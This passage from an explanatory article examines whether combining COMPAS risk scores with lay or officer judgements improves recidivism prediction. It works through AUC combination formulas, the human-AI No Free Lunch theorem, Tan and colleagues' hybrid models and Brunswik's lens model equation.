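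These results hold only under exact symmetry. If only 40% of defendants have a new arrest, a disagreement between two equally accurate signals makes no new arrest more likely. Predicting a new arrest only when both signals predict one then gives an accuracy of 74.2% if the signals are independent and 72.1% if their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5. A classifier can also gain if only the overlap in their mistakes differs by outcome. Suppose the tool and the officer are both right about 60% of the defendants with a new arrest but only about 50% of those without one, and disagree about 20% and 40% of these groups respectively. A disagreement again makes no new arrest more likely, and a classifier that learns this reaches 75% accuracy.

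A classifier can also do better by relying on each signal where it is more accurate. Suppose the tool is right about 80% of younger defendants and 60% of older ones, while the officer is right about 60% of the younger and 80% of the older. If the two age groups are equally large, the tool and the officer are each right about 70% of defendants overall. Following the tool for younger defendants and the officer for older ones raises this to 80%. But the classifier must have each defendant's age as well as the two answers, and this difference between age groups must appear in the past cases it is trained on.

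### Two graded scores

Degrees of confidence can settle disagreements even without such knowledge. The standard mathematical model assumes that scores follow a bell curve among people with the outcome and another bell curve of the same width among people without it. The separation d is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The AUC is then:

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

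Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The √2 appears because the AUC compares two randomly chosen people, and the difference between two independent scores has √2 times the standard deviation of one score. A separation of 1 gives an AUC of 0.76, and a separation of 0.6 gives 0.66.

Let d1 be the tool's separation, d2 the officer's, and r the within-class correlation, which is the correlation between the two scores among cases with the same outcome. Across all cases, two useful scores tend to rise together because both are higher for people who have a new arrest. The within-class correlation excludes this agreement and measures how much the scores rise and fall together for other reasons.

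If r is zero, the squared separations add up, so the combination has a squared separation of d1² + d2². If r is not zero, one can first subtract r times the tool's score from the officer's, with both scores in standard deviations. What remains of the officer's score is uncorrelated with the tool's among people with the same outcome. Its centres are d2 − r·d1 apart, and its standard deviation is √(1 − r²). Adding its squared separation to the tool's gives:

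d² = d1² + (d2 − r·d1)²/(1 − r²)

Multiplying this out gives the more familiar form:

d² = (d1² + d2² − 2·r·d1·d2)/(1 − r²)

Bansal and Pepe (2011), in *When Does Combining Markers Improve Classification Performance*, use this model to study combinations of medical tests. The next table applies the model to a tool with an AUC of 0.76 and two possible officers.

| Within-class correlation r | Combined AUC, officer at 0.66 | Combined AUC, officer at 0.76 |
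|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.795 | 0.841 |
| 0.2 | 0.777 | 0.819 |
| 0.4 | 0.765 | 0.801 |
| 0.6 | 0.760 | 0.785 |
| 0.8 | 0.772 | 0.772 |
| 0.9 | 0.805 | 0.766 |

With the weaker officer, the gain is zero at r = 0.6, because the term d2 − r·d1 vanishes when r = d2/d1, which here is 0.6/1. At that correlation, the officer's rating adds no more than a noisy copy of the tool's score would. Between correlations of about 0.4 and 0.7, the AUC rises by about 0.005 at most, which few studies could detect. Above r = 0.6 the gain returns, but again only with a negative weight on the officer's rating. With the stronger officer, d2/d1 is 1, so the gain shrinks steadily as the correlation rises and disappears only when the two scores are identical. Steyvers and colleagues derive the same expression for a person and an image-recognition program.

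The gain can be exactly zero only if the correlation between the two signals is the same among people with and without the outcome. If the correlation differs between those groups, a flexible classifier can always gain something, though perhaps very little.

This model also shows how much information is lost when a score is reduced to a yes or no. Suppose the tool's and the officer's scores are independent, each has a separation of 1, and half of all defendants have a new arrest. Each score alone, with the best cut-off, has an accuracy of 69%. Combining the two yes-or-no answers leaves accuracy at 69%, but combining the scores themselves raises it to 76%.

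Gains can be modest even when the two signals are uncorrelated. Bansal and Pepe consider CA-125, a blood test that detects about 18% of ovarian cancers two years before symptoms if 5% of healthy women receive a false alarm. Its AUC is about 0.70. Adding an uncorrelated test with an AUC of 0.60 would raise detection only from 18.3% to 20.6%, and adding an uncorrelated one as good as CA-125 would raise it to 27.6%. Pinsky and Zhu (2011), in *Building multi-marker algorithms for disease prediction*, took up the problem after a study in which adding 27 other markers to CA-125 improved prediction little, although many of them predicted well alone. Using a similar model, they found that a positively correlated marker is unlikely to raise the AUC substantially, even if it predicts well alone.

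A negative correlation is much more useful. At r = −0.4, the tool and the weaker officer would together reach an AUC of 0.85. Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino (2013), in *Impact of Correlation on Predictive Ability of Biomarkers*, prove more generally that negative correlation between predictors improves prediction when higher values of each indicate the outcome. But a tool's scores and an officer's judgements are unlikely to be negatively correlated within each class when both are based on the same criminal record.

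A predictor that is useless alone can help too. Suppose a clerk rates only how thoroughly a county records old convictions. Thorough recording inflates some defendants' scores but has nothing to do with new arrests, so the clerk's rating has an AUC of 0.5. If the rating's within-class correlation with the tool's score is 0.6, a classifier can use it to correct the score and raise the AUC from 0.76 to 0.81. Bansal and Pepe showed that poor markers can help in this way when they are correlated with a good one, which is another reason not to judge a signal's contribution by its accuracy alone.

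Some studies appear to contradict the table because they hold something else constant. *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models* reports that the AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.68 as the correlation between predictors rose from −0.2 to 0.4. That comparison fixed each predictor's effect after adjustment for the others, so a higher correlation also made each predictor stronger alone. The table instead fixes how well the tool and the officer each predict alone, which is what an agency usually knows before it combines them.

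### The "No Free Lunch" theorem

The classifier described so far learns from past cases what each combination of score and judgement means. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) ask what one can guarantee without such cases.

They assume two or more predictors that each give a calibrated probability. A strategy is a fixed rule that turns these probabilities into a yes or no, for example by averaging them or by following whichever predictor is more confident. Peng and colleagues call a strategy reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate predictor, in any possible population. This is a much lower bar than complementarity. They prove that every reliable strategy must follow the same predictor in all cases, apart from cases in which another predictor is completely certain. (If the chosen predictor gives exactly 0.5, the strategy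 may settle on either answer but must always use the same one.)

The proof builds populations in which a given strategy fails. The table below shows one such population for plain averaging, with 18 defendants in six groups.

| Group | Defendants | New arrests | Tool | Officer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.88 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
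| D | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| E | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 |

Both predictors are calibrated. The tool gives 0.75 to the eight defendants in groups A and B, six of whom have a new arrest, and 0.33 to the three in groups D and F, one of whom does. The officer's figures follow the same pattern with the groups exchanged. With a cut-off at 0.5, the tool is wrong about groups A and F, and the officer about groups C and D, so each is right about 15 defendants. The average of the two predictions is above 0.5 for everyone, so it is wrong about groups A and D and right about only 14 defendants. Following the more confident predictor is right about the same 14.

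Averaging fails because a predictor's calibration holds only across all the cases given the same probability. Three-quarters of the defendants the tool rates at 0.75 have a new arrest, but none do in the subgroup the officer rates at 0.33. Calibration doesn't guarantee accuracy for such combinations, and a probability of 0.95 could be just as misleading when the other predictor disagrees.

Complete certainty is the exception. If a calibrated predictor gives a probability of exactly 1, every defendant with that score has a new arrest, whatever the other predictor's estimate. A court could therefore follow the tool except where the officer is certain. In the example, this rule corrects the tool's mistake about group F and classifies 16 defendants correctly, more than either predictor alone. Peng and colleagues suggest dividing the work in this way, with one party making the predictions and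 the other overriding only obvious errors. But the guarantee holds only if the officer is right every time they are certain, and feeling certain does not ensure that.

The theorem is about yes-or-no accuracy. Under squared error, the average of two predictors never does worse than the less accurate one. In the example, the tool and the officer each have a mean squared error of 0.12, while their average has an error of 0.09, even though it makes more yes-or-no mistakes.

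The theorem shows that for every strategy that really combines the predictions, some population exists in which the strategy does worse than every predictor, not that averaging usually fails. Further knowledge about the predictors can exclude such populations. Peng and colleagues give independence as an example, citing Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If three jurors are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 78% of the time. But a tool and an officer cannot form a majority when they disagree, and nobody can ensure that their predictions are independent.

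It is more practical to learn a rule from records that contain both predictions and the outcome for each defendant. With enough such records from the population in the table, a classifier would learn that defendants with 0.75 from one predictor and 0.33 from the other never have a new arrest. It would predict no arrest for groups A and D and get all 18 defendants right. This does not contradict the theorem, because the rule is learned from data on how the two predictions and the outcome occur together. Separate evaluations of the tool and the officer, even with thousands of cases in each, could confirm that both are calibrated, but they could not show how often defendants have a new arrest when the two disagree.

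## The recidivism test: COMPAS scores and lay predictions combined

Records for 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, each contain a risk score from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), predictions from 20 lay people, and whether the defendant was arrested again within two years. COMPAS rates a defendant's risk from 1 to 10.

The lay predictions come from Dressel and Farid's *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), which compared COMPAS with people who had little or no criminal justice expertise. They hired 400 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave each of them short descriptions of 50 defendants. Each description contained seven facts: the defendant's sex and age, the current charge, whether it was a felony or a misdemeanour, and the numbers of adult prior offences,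 juvenile felonies and juvenile misdemeanours. The workers predicted, yes or no, whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. After each answer they learned whether it was right and how accurate they had been so far.

*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) puts the average accuracy of a single worker in this experiment at 62%. Pooling the 20 answers for each defendant raised accuracy to 67.0%, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS, according to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). The crowd and COMPAS gave the same answer for 69.2% of defendants and disagreed on the other 308. The two accuracies imply that the crowd was right in 163 of these cases and COMPAS in 145, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

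Dressel and Farid concluded that COMPAS may not be worth using if untrained people predict as well as it does. The same results seem encouraging for anyone hoping to combine the two. The people and the software were equally accurate but disagreed about almost a third of cases, so they can't have made all the same mistakes.

### Turning 20 votes into a score

Tan and colleagues tested whether a hybrid model could exploit these disagreements. They turned the workers' answers into a human risk score by counting the yes votes for each defendant and dividing by two, so 14 yes votes out of 20 gave a score of 7. This put the human scores on roughly the same scale as COMPAS scores. On average, 80% of the workers who judged the same defendant agreed with each other.

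To compare yes-or-no predictions, they counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of a new arrest, so 10 votes out of 20 counted as a yes. At this cut-off, the human score and COMPAS had about the same accuracy and the same rates of false positives and false negatives. Counting ties as a yes may be why the human score's accuracy is 65% to 66% here and not 67.0%.

Dressel and Farid also ran a second version of the experiment, in which a different group of workers saw each defendant's race. These workers were right about 66.5% of defendants, and Tan and colleagues built a second human score from their votes. The two human scores were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.93, but COMPAS differed noticeably from both, with correlations of only 0.52 and 0.53.

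### Where the mistakes fell

The next table shows how often each predictor was right. The last column gives the shares expected if their mistakes were independent, calculated from each predictor's overall accuracy.

| | Observed share | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49.0% | 42.3% |
| Only COMPAS right | 16.2% | 22.9% |
| Only the workers right | 15.9% | 22.6% |
| Both wrong | 18.9% | 12.2% |

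COMPAS and the workers were both wrong about 189 defendants, compared with about 122 if their mistakes had been independent. If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer as 0, the correlation between their mistakes is about 0.29. The earlier table of 1,000 defendants and two yes-or-no signals uses the same measure, and 0.29 lies between its rows for 0 and 0.5. The correlation rises to about 0.54 if a wrong yes counts as +1 and a wrong no as −1, as with Officer A, because two wrong answers about the same defendant are always wrong in the same direction.

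The mistakes made by COMPAS and the lay participants overlap only moderately. Tan and colleagues found that the defendants whom both got right were mostly easy to predict. Those whom both correctly predicted would be arrested again had 7.9 prior offences on average, and those whom both correctly predicted would not be had 0.34. They found no pattern among the 18.9% whom both got wrong. These defendants resembled the others in age and record but had the opposite outcome.

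The workers were right about 68% of the defendants who had a new arrest and COMPAS about only 62%, while COMPAS did better among those who had none, with 69% against 64%. This difference mostly reflects how often each one predicted a new arrest. Since 48% of the defendants had one, these rates mean that the workers predicted a new arrest for about 51% of defendants and COMPAS for about 46%. Anyone who predicts new arrests more often will catch more of the people who have one and wrongly flag more of those who don't. No rule can send the defendants who will have a new arrest to the workers and the rest to COMPAS, since that would require knowing the outcome.

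A yes-or-no rule can gain little from the cases where the workers and COMPAS disagree. In the test results that Tan and colleagues report for this group, defendants were rearrested in about 46% of the cases where only the workers predicted it, and in about 41% of those where only COMPAS did. Both figures are below half, so the best rule is to predict no new arrest whenever the two disagree. That rule would be right in about 56% of the disagreements, bringing overall accuracy to about 67%. This is roughly two percentage points more than COMPAS alone, and no more than Dressel and Farid reported for the crowd alone.

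### The hybrid models

Tan and colleagues had more to work with than yes-or-no answers, because both scores are graded. They tried several kinds of hybrid model:

- Weighted averages of the scores, with weights that a model learned from past cases.
- Direct hybrids, which predict a new arrest from both scores, the facts about the defendant, and the race, gender and age of the workers.
- Indirect hybrids, which first predict whether COMPAS or the human score will be right about a defendant, and then adopt that score's prediction.

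They trained the models as random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Ten times, they trained on a random 80% of the defendants and tested on the other 20%. They did this once with all defendants and once with only those on whom the two scores disagreed, where a hybrid has the most room to improve prediction.

The table gives the AUCs for the version in which workers did not see race. The figure after each ± is the standard deviation across the ten test sets.

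| Model | All defendants | Disagreements only |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS alone | 0.71 ± 0.03 | 0.49 ± 0.06 |
| Human score alone | 0.72 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.05 |
| Facts about the defendant alone | 0.69 ± 0.02 | 0.52 ± 0.07 |
| Facts and human score | 0.70 ± 0.03 | 0.59 ± 0.07 |
| Random pick between the two scores | 0.72 ± 0.04 | 0.55 ± 0.08 |
| Learned weighted average | 0.74 ± 0.03 | 0.51 ± 0.05 |
| Direct hybrid | 0.72 ± 0.04 | 0.60 ± 0.07 |
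| Oracle | 0.85 ± 0.03 | – |

Across all defendants, the best hybrid was the learned weighted average. Its AUC of 0.74 was 0.02 higher than the human score's and 0.03 higher than COMPAS's. The more flexible direct hybrid did no better than the human score alone. Adding the second crowd's score did not help either, as one would expect given that the two crowds' scores have a correlation of 0.93. The best model with all three scores reached an AUC of 0.73.

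The oracle's AUC of 0.85 is much higher, but an oracle knows the outcomes in advance. Tan and colleagues tried to get close to that figure with the indirect hybrids and could not. When the workers and COMPAS disagreed, the cases that the workers got right looked too much like the ones that COMPAS got right, so a model had little basis for choosing between the two predictions. Among these disagreements, the indirect hybrid had an AUC of 0.56, the same as the human score alone.

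The AUCs in the last column are low partly because this group contains only cases on which COMPAS and the lay predictions disagree. If two predictors are equally accurate overall, each must be right in about half of the cases on which they disagree, however accurate they are on the rest. COMPAS's AUC of 0.49 is therefore not evidence that the tool fails for a particular kind of defendant. The selection also explains why the weighted average was the best model overall but one of the worst here. One score is high when the other is low, so averaging them cancels most of the information in each.

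The direct hybrid was the best model for the disagreements, with an AUC of 0.60. A model without COMPAS, using only the facts and the human score, had an AUC of 0.59. Tan and colleagues describe the improvements as marginal and in many cases within the margin of error. They conclude that human and COMPAS decisions differed, "but not in ways that could be leveraged" to improve prediction.

### How large a gain to expect

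That conclusion is easy to read as a finding of zero gain. The bell-curve formula for the AUC of two combined scores suggests otherwise.

The formula needs the within-class correlation, but the 0.52 that Tan and colleagues report is the correlation across all defendants, which is higher when both scores are useful. If p is the share of defendants with a new arrest, d1 and d2 are the two separations and r is the within-class correlation, the correlation across all defendants is:

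(r + p(1 − p)·d1·d2)/√((1 + p(1 − p)·d1²)(1 + p(1 − p)·d2²))

AUCs of 0.71 and 0.72 correspond to separations of about 0.78 and 0.82, and p is 0.48. Setting the expression equal to 0.52 and solving for r gives a within-class correlation of about 0.44.

| Within-class correlation | Predicted AUC of the best combination |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 |
| 0.44 (estimated) | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.72 (no gain) |

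If the two scores were independent, combining them could have raised the AUC by 0.07 over the human score alone. Their correlation reduces that gain to about 0.03. The gain would vanish only at a within-class correlation of about 0.95, far from the estimate. These figures are approximate because real scores on a ten-point scale do not follow bell curves exactly, but the learned weighted average had an AUC of 0.74, very close to the prediction.

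An AUC gain of 0.02 or 0.03 is hard to detect in these test sets, which each contained 200 defendants, about 96 of whom had a new arrest. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.036 for the AUC in a test set like this, in line with the reported standard deviations. Comparing two models on the same defendants removes some of the chance variation, but in any one test set the difference between their AUCs still has a standard error of about 0.02, which is about as large as the expected gain.

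Averaging over ten test sets reduces the noise, but by less than averaging over ten separate samples would, because all ten sets come from the same 1,000 people. If every defendant appeared in a test set exactly once, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.009, and a gain of 0.02 would only just be statistically significant. A study would need roughly 1,600 test defendants to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.02 at the conventional 5% level.

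The observed gain may also be partly luck. The 0.74 comes from the best of several hybrids, and chance tends to inflate the best of several noisy results a little. Picking at random between COMPAS and the human score from the workers who saw race gave an AUC of 0.73, which is higher than either score alone and only 0.01 below the best hybrid. A random choice cannot add any information about a defendant, so its AUC should have been no higher than that of the single scores.

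The uncertainty is even larger for defendants on whom COMPAS and people disagreed. Tan and colleagues give the size of this group as both 32% of defendants and 340 people, while their counts by race add up to 314. If the group has 340 people, a test set has only 68, and the standard error of an AUC is about 0.07. The best hybrid's AUC of 0.60 is therefore less than two standard errors from chance, and its lead of 0.01 over the model without COMPAS is too small to be meaningful. Results by race are even less certain. For the 31 defendants who were neither black nor white, one hybrid had an AUC of 0.64 with a standard deviation of 0.33.

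The data are therefore what we would expect if combining the two gives a small real improvement, but they don't prove that improvement, let alone rule it out.

### Judgement without private information

The main reason to expect a person to improve on a risk score is that they may know something the score doesn't reflect. The workers in this test knew only seven facts about each defendant, all of which were already in the data. They never met the defendants, read their files or heard about a new job. Any extra information was in the COMPAS score, which uses 137 items by Dressel and Farid's count.

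A model with the same seven facts as the workers and unlimited past cases could learn everything about a defendant's risk that can be inferred from the workers' votes, so adding the votes would not improve its predictions. This is one of the exact conditions for zero gain, but it applies to the facts, not to the COMPAS score. COMPAS compresses its items into a number from 1 to 10 and may give some of them too little weight. Tan and colleagues found that the workers gave more weight than COMPAS did to the number of prior offences and to whether the charge was a felony. The votes could therefore still improve on the COMPAS score, much as an officer can improve on a tool that stops counting convictions at five.

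The votes also helped when the model had too few cases to learn from. Among the disagreements, a random forest that used only the facts had an AUC of 0.52, and adding the human score raised it to 0.59, although the margins of error overlap. On all defendants, the human score alone (0.72) did slightly better than a random forest trained on the facts of 800 people (0.69). The workers already had some general idea of how age and criminal record relate to crime, which the feedback may have sharpened, while the forest had to learn this from its training data.

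That advantage shrinks with more data. Lin and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on the 6,214 defendants in the full Broward County dataset whom Dressel and Farid had not used. The model predicted correctly for 68% of the other 1,000. An agency with that many records would have less need for a crowd's predictions from the same facts.

### Other explanations for the small gain

Tan and colleagues offer several other reasons for their result, including noisy outcome data. Some people commit crimes without being arrested, and heavier policing in poorer neighbourhoods makes an arrest more likely there. If half of all defendants had a new arrest and one label in ten were wrong at random, every AUC would move a fifth of the way towards 0.5. The gap between any two AUCs would also shrink by a fifth, so a true gain of 0.03 would appear as 0.024. Random errors would therefore make a gain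 harder to detect but would not erase it. Errors from uneven policing are not random, and their effect is harder to work out.

Recidivism may also be too unpredictable for any model to do much better. In Pacific Standard's *Does Big Data Belong in Courtrooms?*, Farid observes that neither people nor algorithms could exceed 65% accuracy, however much data the algorithms had. He says this suggests, but doesn't prove, that there is no further signal to find. Lin and colleagues reached 68% on the same defendants, which puts the ceiling only slightly higher. Tan and colleagues think the limited information about each defendant is probably part of the problem. Many defendants look alike when little more than their age and criminal record is known. Without richer data, it is impossible to tell whether accuracy is limited by missing information or by the unpredictability of recidivism itself.

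They also mention the small sample and the workers' lack of expertise. Unlike the other explanations, the small sample accounts for the wide margins of error rather than for a small true gain. A larger study with the same workers and the same seven facts would measure the gain more precisely, but the bell-curve estimate suggests it would still find a gain of only about 0.03.

### Did the experiment flatter the workers?

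Several researchers objected that Dressel and Farid's design made lay judgement look better than unaided judgement in court. If they are right, the lay predictions were unusually good, yet combining them with COMPAS scores still did little to improve prediction.

Lin and colleagues tested this with 645 new workers, who gave 32,250 predictions as probabilities. They replicated the result under the original conditions. Workers were right 64% of the time with feedback and 62% without it, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

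Workers were less accurate than COMPAS when the researchers changed the outcome to a new arrest for a violent crime. In the original data, 48% of defendants had a new arrest, so a person who says yes about half the time starts with roughly the right rate. Only 11% had a new arrest for a violent crime. On this outcome, workers were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it, while COMPAS was right 89% of the time. Predicting "no" for everyone would have done about as well as COMPAS. The researchers had told all the workers how rare the outcome was, but those without feedback kept overestimating the risk.

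This failure matters less than it seems for a hybrid model, because a classifier trained on past cases can learn that workers' estimates are generally too high and scale them down. It cannot correct a poor ranking of defendants, which was the second weakness Lin and colleagues found. They used two further datasets with scores from the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), another widely used risk tool. Some workers saw only age, sex and the number of past arrests, while others saw a fuller description that included ten LSI-R risk factors, such as employment and drug use.

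With the short descriptions, workers ranked defendants about as well as statistical models that used the same facts. The fuller descriptions improved the models' rankings but hardly changed the workers'. In the dataset where only 9% returned to prison, the half of the group that workers without feedback rated as riskiest contained 58% of those who did, compared with 50% for a random half. The half rated as riskiest by the LSI-R contained 74%, and the half rated as riskiest by the researchers' own model contained 80%. In the other dataset, where 29% had a new arrest, the figures were 57% for the workers, 62% for the LSI-R and 66% for the researchers' model.

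So extra information widened the gap between people and tools, which usually leaves a hybrid with less to gain from the person. This does not show that extra information is useless to people in general. The added facts all came from the tool's own list, and workers read them as one-sentence summaries, so this experiment did not test private information either.

The short descriptions also spared the workers from having to sort relevant facts from irrelevant ones, a point Holsinger and colleagues had stressed in their rejoinder to Dressel and Farid. Lin and colleagues accept that their fuller descriptions have the same limitation, because everything in them was relevant to risk. They regard both experiments as tests of structured judgement, which earlier research has found to be more accurate than unstructured judgement.

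Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, reanalysed Dressel and Farid's data with other measures of prediction quality. According to PoliSciData, a site that summarises political science research, statistical models gave better probabilities than the crowd, despite similar accuracy. This is plausible because the workers answered only yes or no. If all 20 think that a defendant has a 60% chance of a new arrest, all 20 will answer yes, and the share of yes votes will be 100%. Vote shares therefore exaggerate confidence. A learned model can correct for this, but a plain average of the vote share and a calibrated probability would keep part of the exaggeration.

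The human score also differs from ordinary judgement because it pools 20 people's answers, whereas a court has one officer or judge for each case. Lin and colleagues point out that the AUC Dressel and Farid reported describes the crowd, which often does better than its average member. In the bell-curve model, an accuracy of 62% corresponds to an AUC of about 0.67. If a single worker's judgement is the crowd's plus individual noise, its within-class correlation with COMPAS falls to about 0.33, and combining it with COMPAS gives an AUC of about 0.73. That is about 0.02 more than COMPAS alone, half of what the crowd's score could add. Even this gain assumes that the worker gives a graded estimate rather than just a yes or no.

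### What lay people can show about judges

Dressel and Farid did not accept that feedback made their experiment unrealistic. In Scientific American's *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?*, Farid argues that judges and probation officers build up knowledge of defendants over many years, so brief feedback gives lay workers only a little of the knowledge that professionals already have. Lin and colleagues reply in effect that people learn little from experience without knowing the outcomes, and a judge may never find out what happened to the people they sentenced or released. They also cite several studies in which algorithms predicted recidivism better than judges and correctional officers did. On accuracy alone, the evidence favours Lin and colleagues.

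A professional can be less accurate than a tool and still add useful information to its score, but lay workers are a poor substitute for professionals in testing this. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) makes a reasonable case that lay studies can reveal general patterns and that lay accuracy can arguably serve as a benchmark for experts. Neither use tells us much about what professionals know beyond the score. An officer who interviews Daniel learns about his new job and his sister's home, which lay workers could not learn from the seven facts they read about him.

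Tan and colleagues therefore call for data from judges in real legal settings, including what additional information a judge used. Such data are hard to collect. Court records normally contain the decision, such as bail or detention, but not the judge's estimate of the risk. The decision also affects the outcome. A defendant who stays in jail cannot be arrested again, so nobody can check the prediction that led to his detention. Lin and colleagues suggest that courts could require judges to record their own risk estimates and then tell them how those predictions turned out. They propose this to improve judges' predictions, but if judges recorded their estimates before seeing a risk score, researchers could also use the records to measure what the judges' own judgement adds to the score.

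## Why people and risk tools make the same mistakes

COMPAS and the lay workers were wrong about the same defendants more often than they would have been if their mistakes had been independent. Predictors can share mistakes because they use the same facts, because nobody could have foreseen the outcome, or because the record of the outcome is wrong. Better information can remove some of this overlap, but some would remain even if both predictors were as good as possible.

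### The same few facts

Suppose 100 defendants are all 23 years old with three prior convictions, and police rearrest 60 of them within two years. If a tool and an officer both consider only age and criminal record, they have to treat all 100 alike. When both predict rearrest, they are wrong about the same 40 people, and no weighting of the two predictions can correct those errors.

Suppose that half of these defendants have a job. Police rearrest 20 of the 50 with a job and 40 of the 50 without one. An officer who asks about work and predicts a new arrest only for those without a job is wrong about 30 people, 20 with a job and 10 without. The tool is still wrong about 40, but the officer now shares only 10 of those mistakes.

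This kind of overlap is the easiest to reduce, provided someone can find another fact that predicts the outcome. It probably explains part of the overlap in the Broward County data, where Tan and colleagues found that COMPAS and the workers both relied heavily on age and prior offences.

### The lens model equation

Psychologists have a formula for how much of a person's accuracy comes from recorded facts and how much comes from anything else. It belongs to Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which people use imperfect clues, called cues, to judge something they cannot observe directly. In *Brunswik's Lens Model*, Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025) credit the equation to two 1964 papers, one by Hursch, Hammond and Hursch and the other by Tucker. They also describe an early application in which ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses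 to ink-blot tests. The median correlation between a psychologist's estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47.

To apply the equation to risk prediction, one fits two linear formulas to the same cues, such as age and number of convictions. One formula predicts the outcome and the other predicts the officer's judgement. The equation is then:

ra = G·Re·Rs + C·√((1 − Re²)(1 − Rs²))

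- ra, achievement, is the correlation between the judgement and the outcome.
- Re, predictability, is the correlation between the outcome and the formula that predicts it.
- Rs, consistency, is the correlation between the judgement and the formula that predicts it.
- G, matching, is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is 1 if the officer weights the cues in the same proportions as the best formula for the outcome.
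- C, the residual correlation, is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained.

The equation has only two terms because the unexplained parts of the judgement and the outcome are uncorrelated with the cues, and therefore with both formulas' predictions. Any correlation between the judgement and the outcome must come from their predicted parts, their unexplained parts, or both.

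C shows whether a person knows something beyond the linear model. Suppose the formula for the officer's judgements predicts that she will give Daniel 0.55, but she gives him 0.40. C is positive if new arrests are less common than the outcome formula predicts when she goes below the figure her own formula predicts, and more common when she goes above it. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give two possible reasons for a positive C. The officer may be using a fact that the researchers left out, or she may be using the recorded cues in a way that a linear formula cannot capture, such as giving convictions more weight when a defendant is young. A more flexible tool could learn to use the recorded cues in the same way, but it could not recover the missing fact.

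Suppose that Re is 0.5, Rs is 0.8, G is 0.9 and C is 0.1. The first term is 0.36 and the second is 0.05, so the officer's achievement is 0.41. If the tool uses the best linear formula, its score correlates with her judgement at G·Rs, or 0.72, even if she has never seen the score. The part of her judgement that follows the cues adds nothing to a model that already has them, so only the unexplained part can improve the prediction. Adding her judgement to the best linear model of the cues reduces that model's mean squared error by a fraction C², or 1%.

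Karelaia and Hogarth collected results for 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers. G·Rs averaged 0.66, while C averaged only 0.05. Karelaia and Hogarth set C to zero for the many laboratory papers that did not report it. C averaged 0.03 when researchers gave people the cues. It averaged 0.13 when people had to find or assess the cues themselves, which suggests they used information the researchers had not included. But even a C of 0.13 would reduce the error of the best linear formula by less than 2%.

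A person can have useful knowledge and still have a small C, because inconsistent judgements lower it. If nine-tenths of the variance in the unexplained part of the officer's judgements is random variation from case to case, and the rest is knowledge that has a correlation of 0.5 with the unexplained part of the outcome, C is only about 0.16. Averaging the judgements of ten officers with the same knowledge but independent random variation would remove some of the inconsistency and raise C to about 0.36.

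### Outcomes nobody could foresee

Two predictors can use completely different methods and still have highly correlated errors if much of the outcome is unforeseeable. Among the 100 defendants aged 23, someone who knows only age and record can do no better than predict 0.60 for everyone. The mean squared error is then 0.60 × 0.40, or 0.24. Someone who also knows which defendants have jobs can predict 0.40 for one half and 0.80 for the other, which lowers the error to 0.20. If no other available fact helps, this 0.20 is irreducible uncertainty, which is part of every predictor's error.

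Suppose a tool and an officer each have a mean squared error of 0.22, of which 0.20 is unforeseeable and 0.02 is avoidable, and that their avoidable errors are unrelated. They share only the unforeseeable part, so the product of their errors averages 0.20, and the correlation between their errors is 0.20/0.22, or about 0.91.

Averaging the predictions halves the avoidable error, from 0.02 to 0.01, but leaves the unforeseeable error at 0.20. The total therefore falls by less than 5%, from 0.22 to 0.21. The next table keeps each predictor's total error at 0.22 and changes only how much of the avoidable error the predictors share.

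| Avoidable error | Error correlation | Error of the average | Avoidable error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 0.91 | 0.210 | 50% |
| Half shared | 0.95 | 0.215 | 25% |
| All shared | 1.00 | 0.220 | None |

A high error correlation is therefore poor evidence that a tool and a person reason alike. In this example, the correlation of 0.91 comes entirely from the outcome both are predicting. Two predictors that both gave every defendant the best possible probability would have an error correlation of 1, and combining them would not improve prediction.

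The difference between the predictions is more informative, because subtracting one error from the other removes the unforeseeable part they share. In the first row of the table, the squared difference averages 0.04. A quarter of that, 0.01, is how much averaging the predictions reduces the mean squared error when the two predictors are equally accurate. An agency can measure the difference before outcomes are known, but it needs the outcomes to find out whether the predictors are equally accurate.

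New information can reduce irreducible uncertainty, as employment did here, but at some point there may be no further facts to collect.

### Mistakes in the record

Agencies want to know whether a person will commit another crime, but they usually have only arrest records. Suppose the tool and the officer both give a defendant a risk of 0.80, and he commits a burglary that the police never solve. The record shows no new arrest, so both predictions have an error of +0.80. Measured against what he actually did, both errors are only −0.20, so the large error they seem to share comes from the missing arrest.

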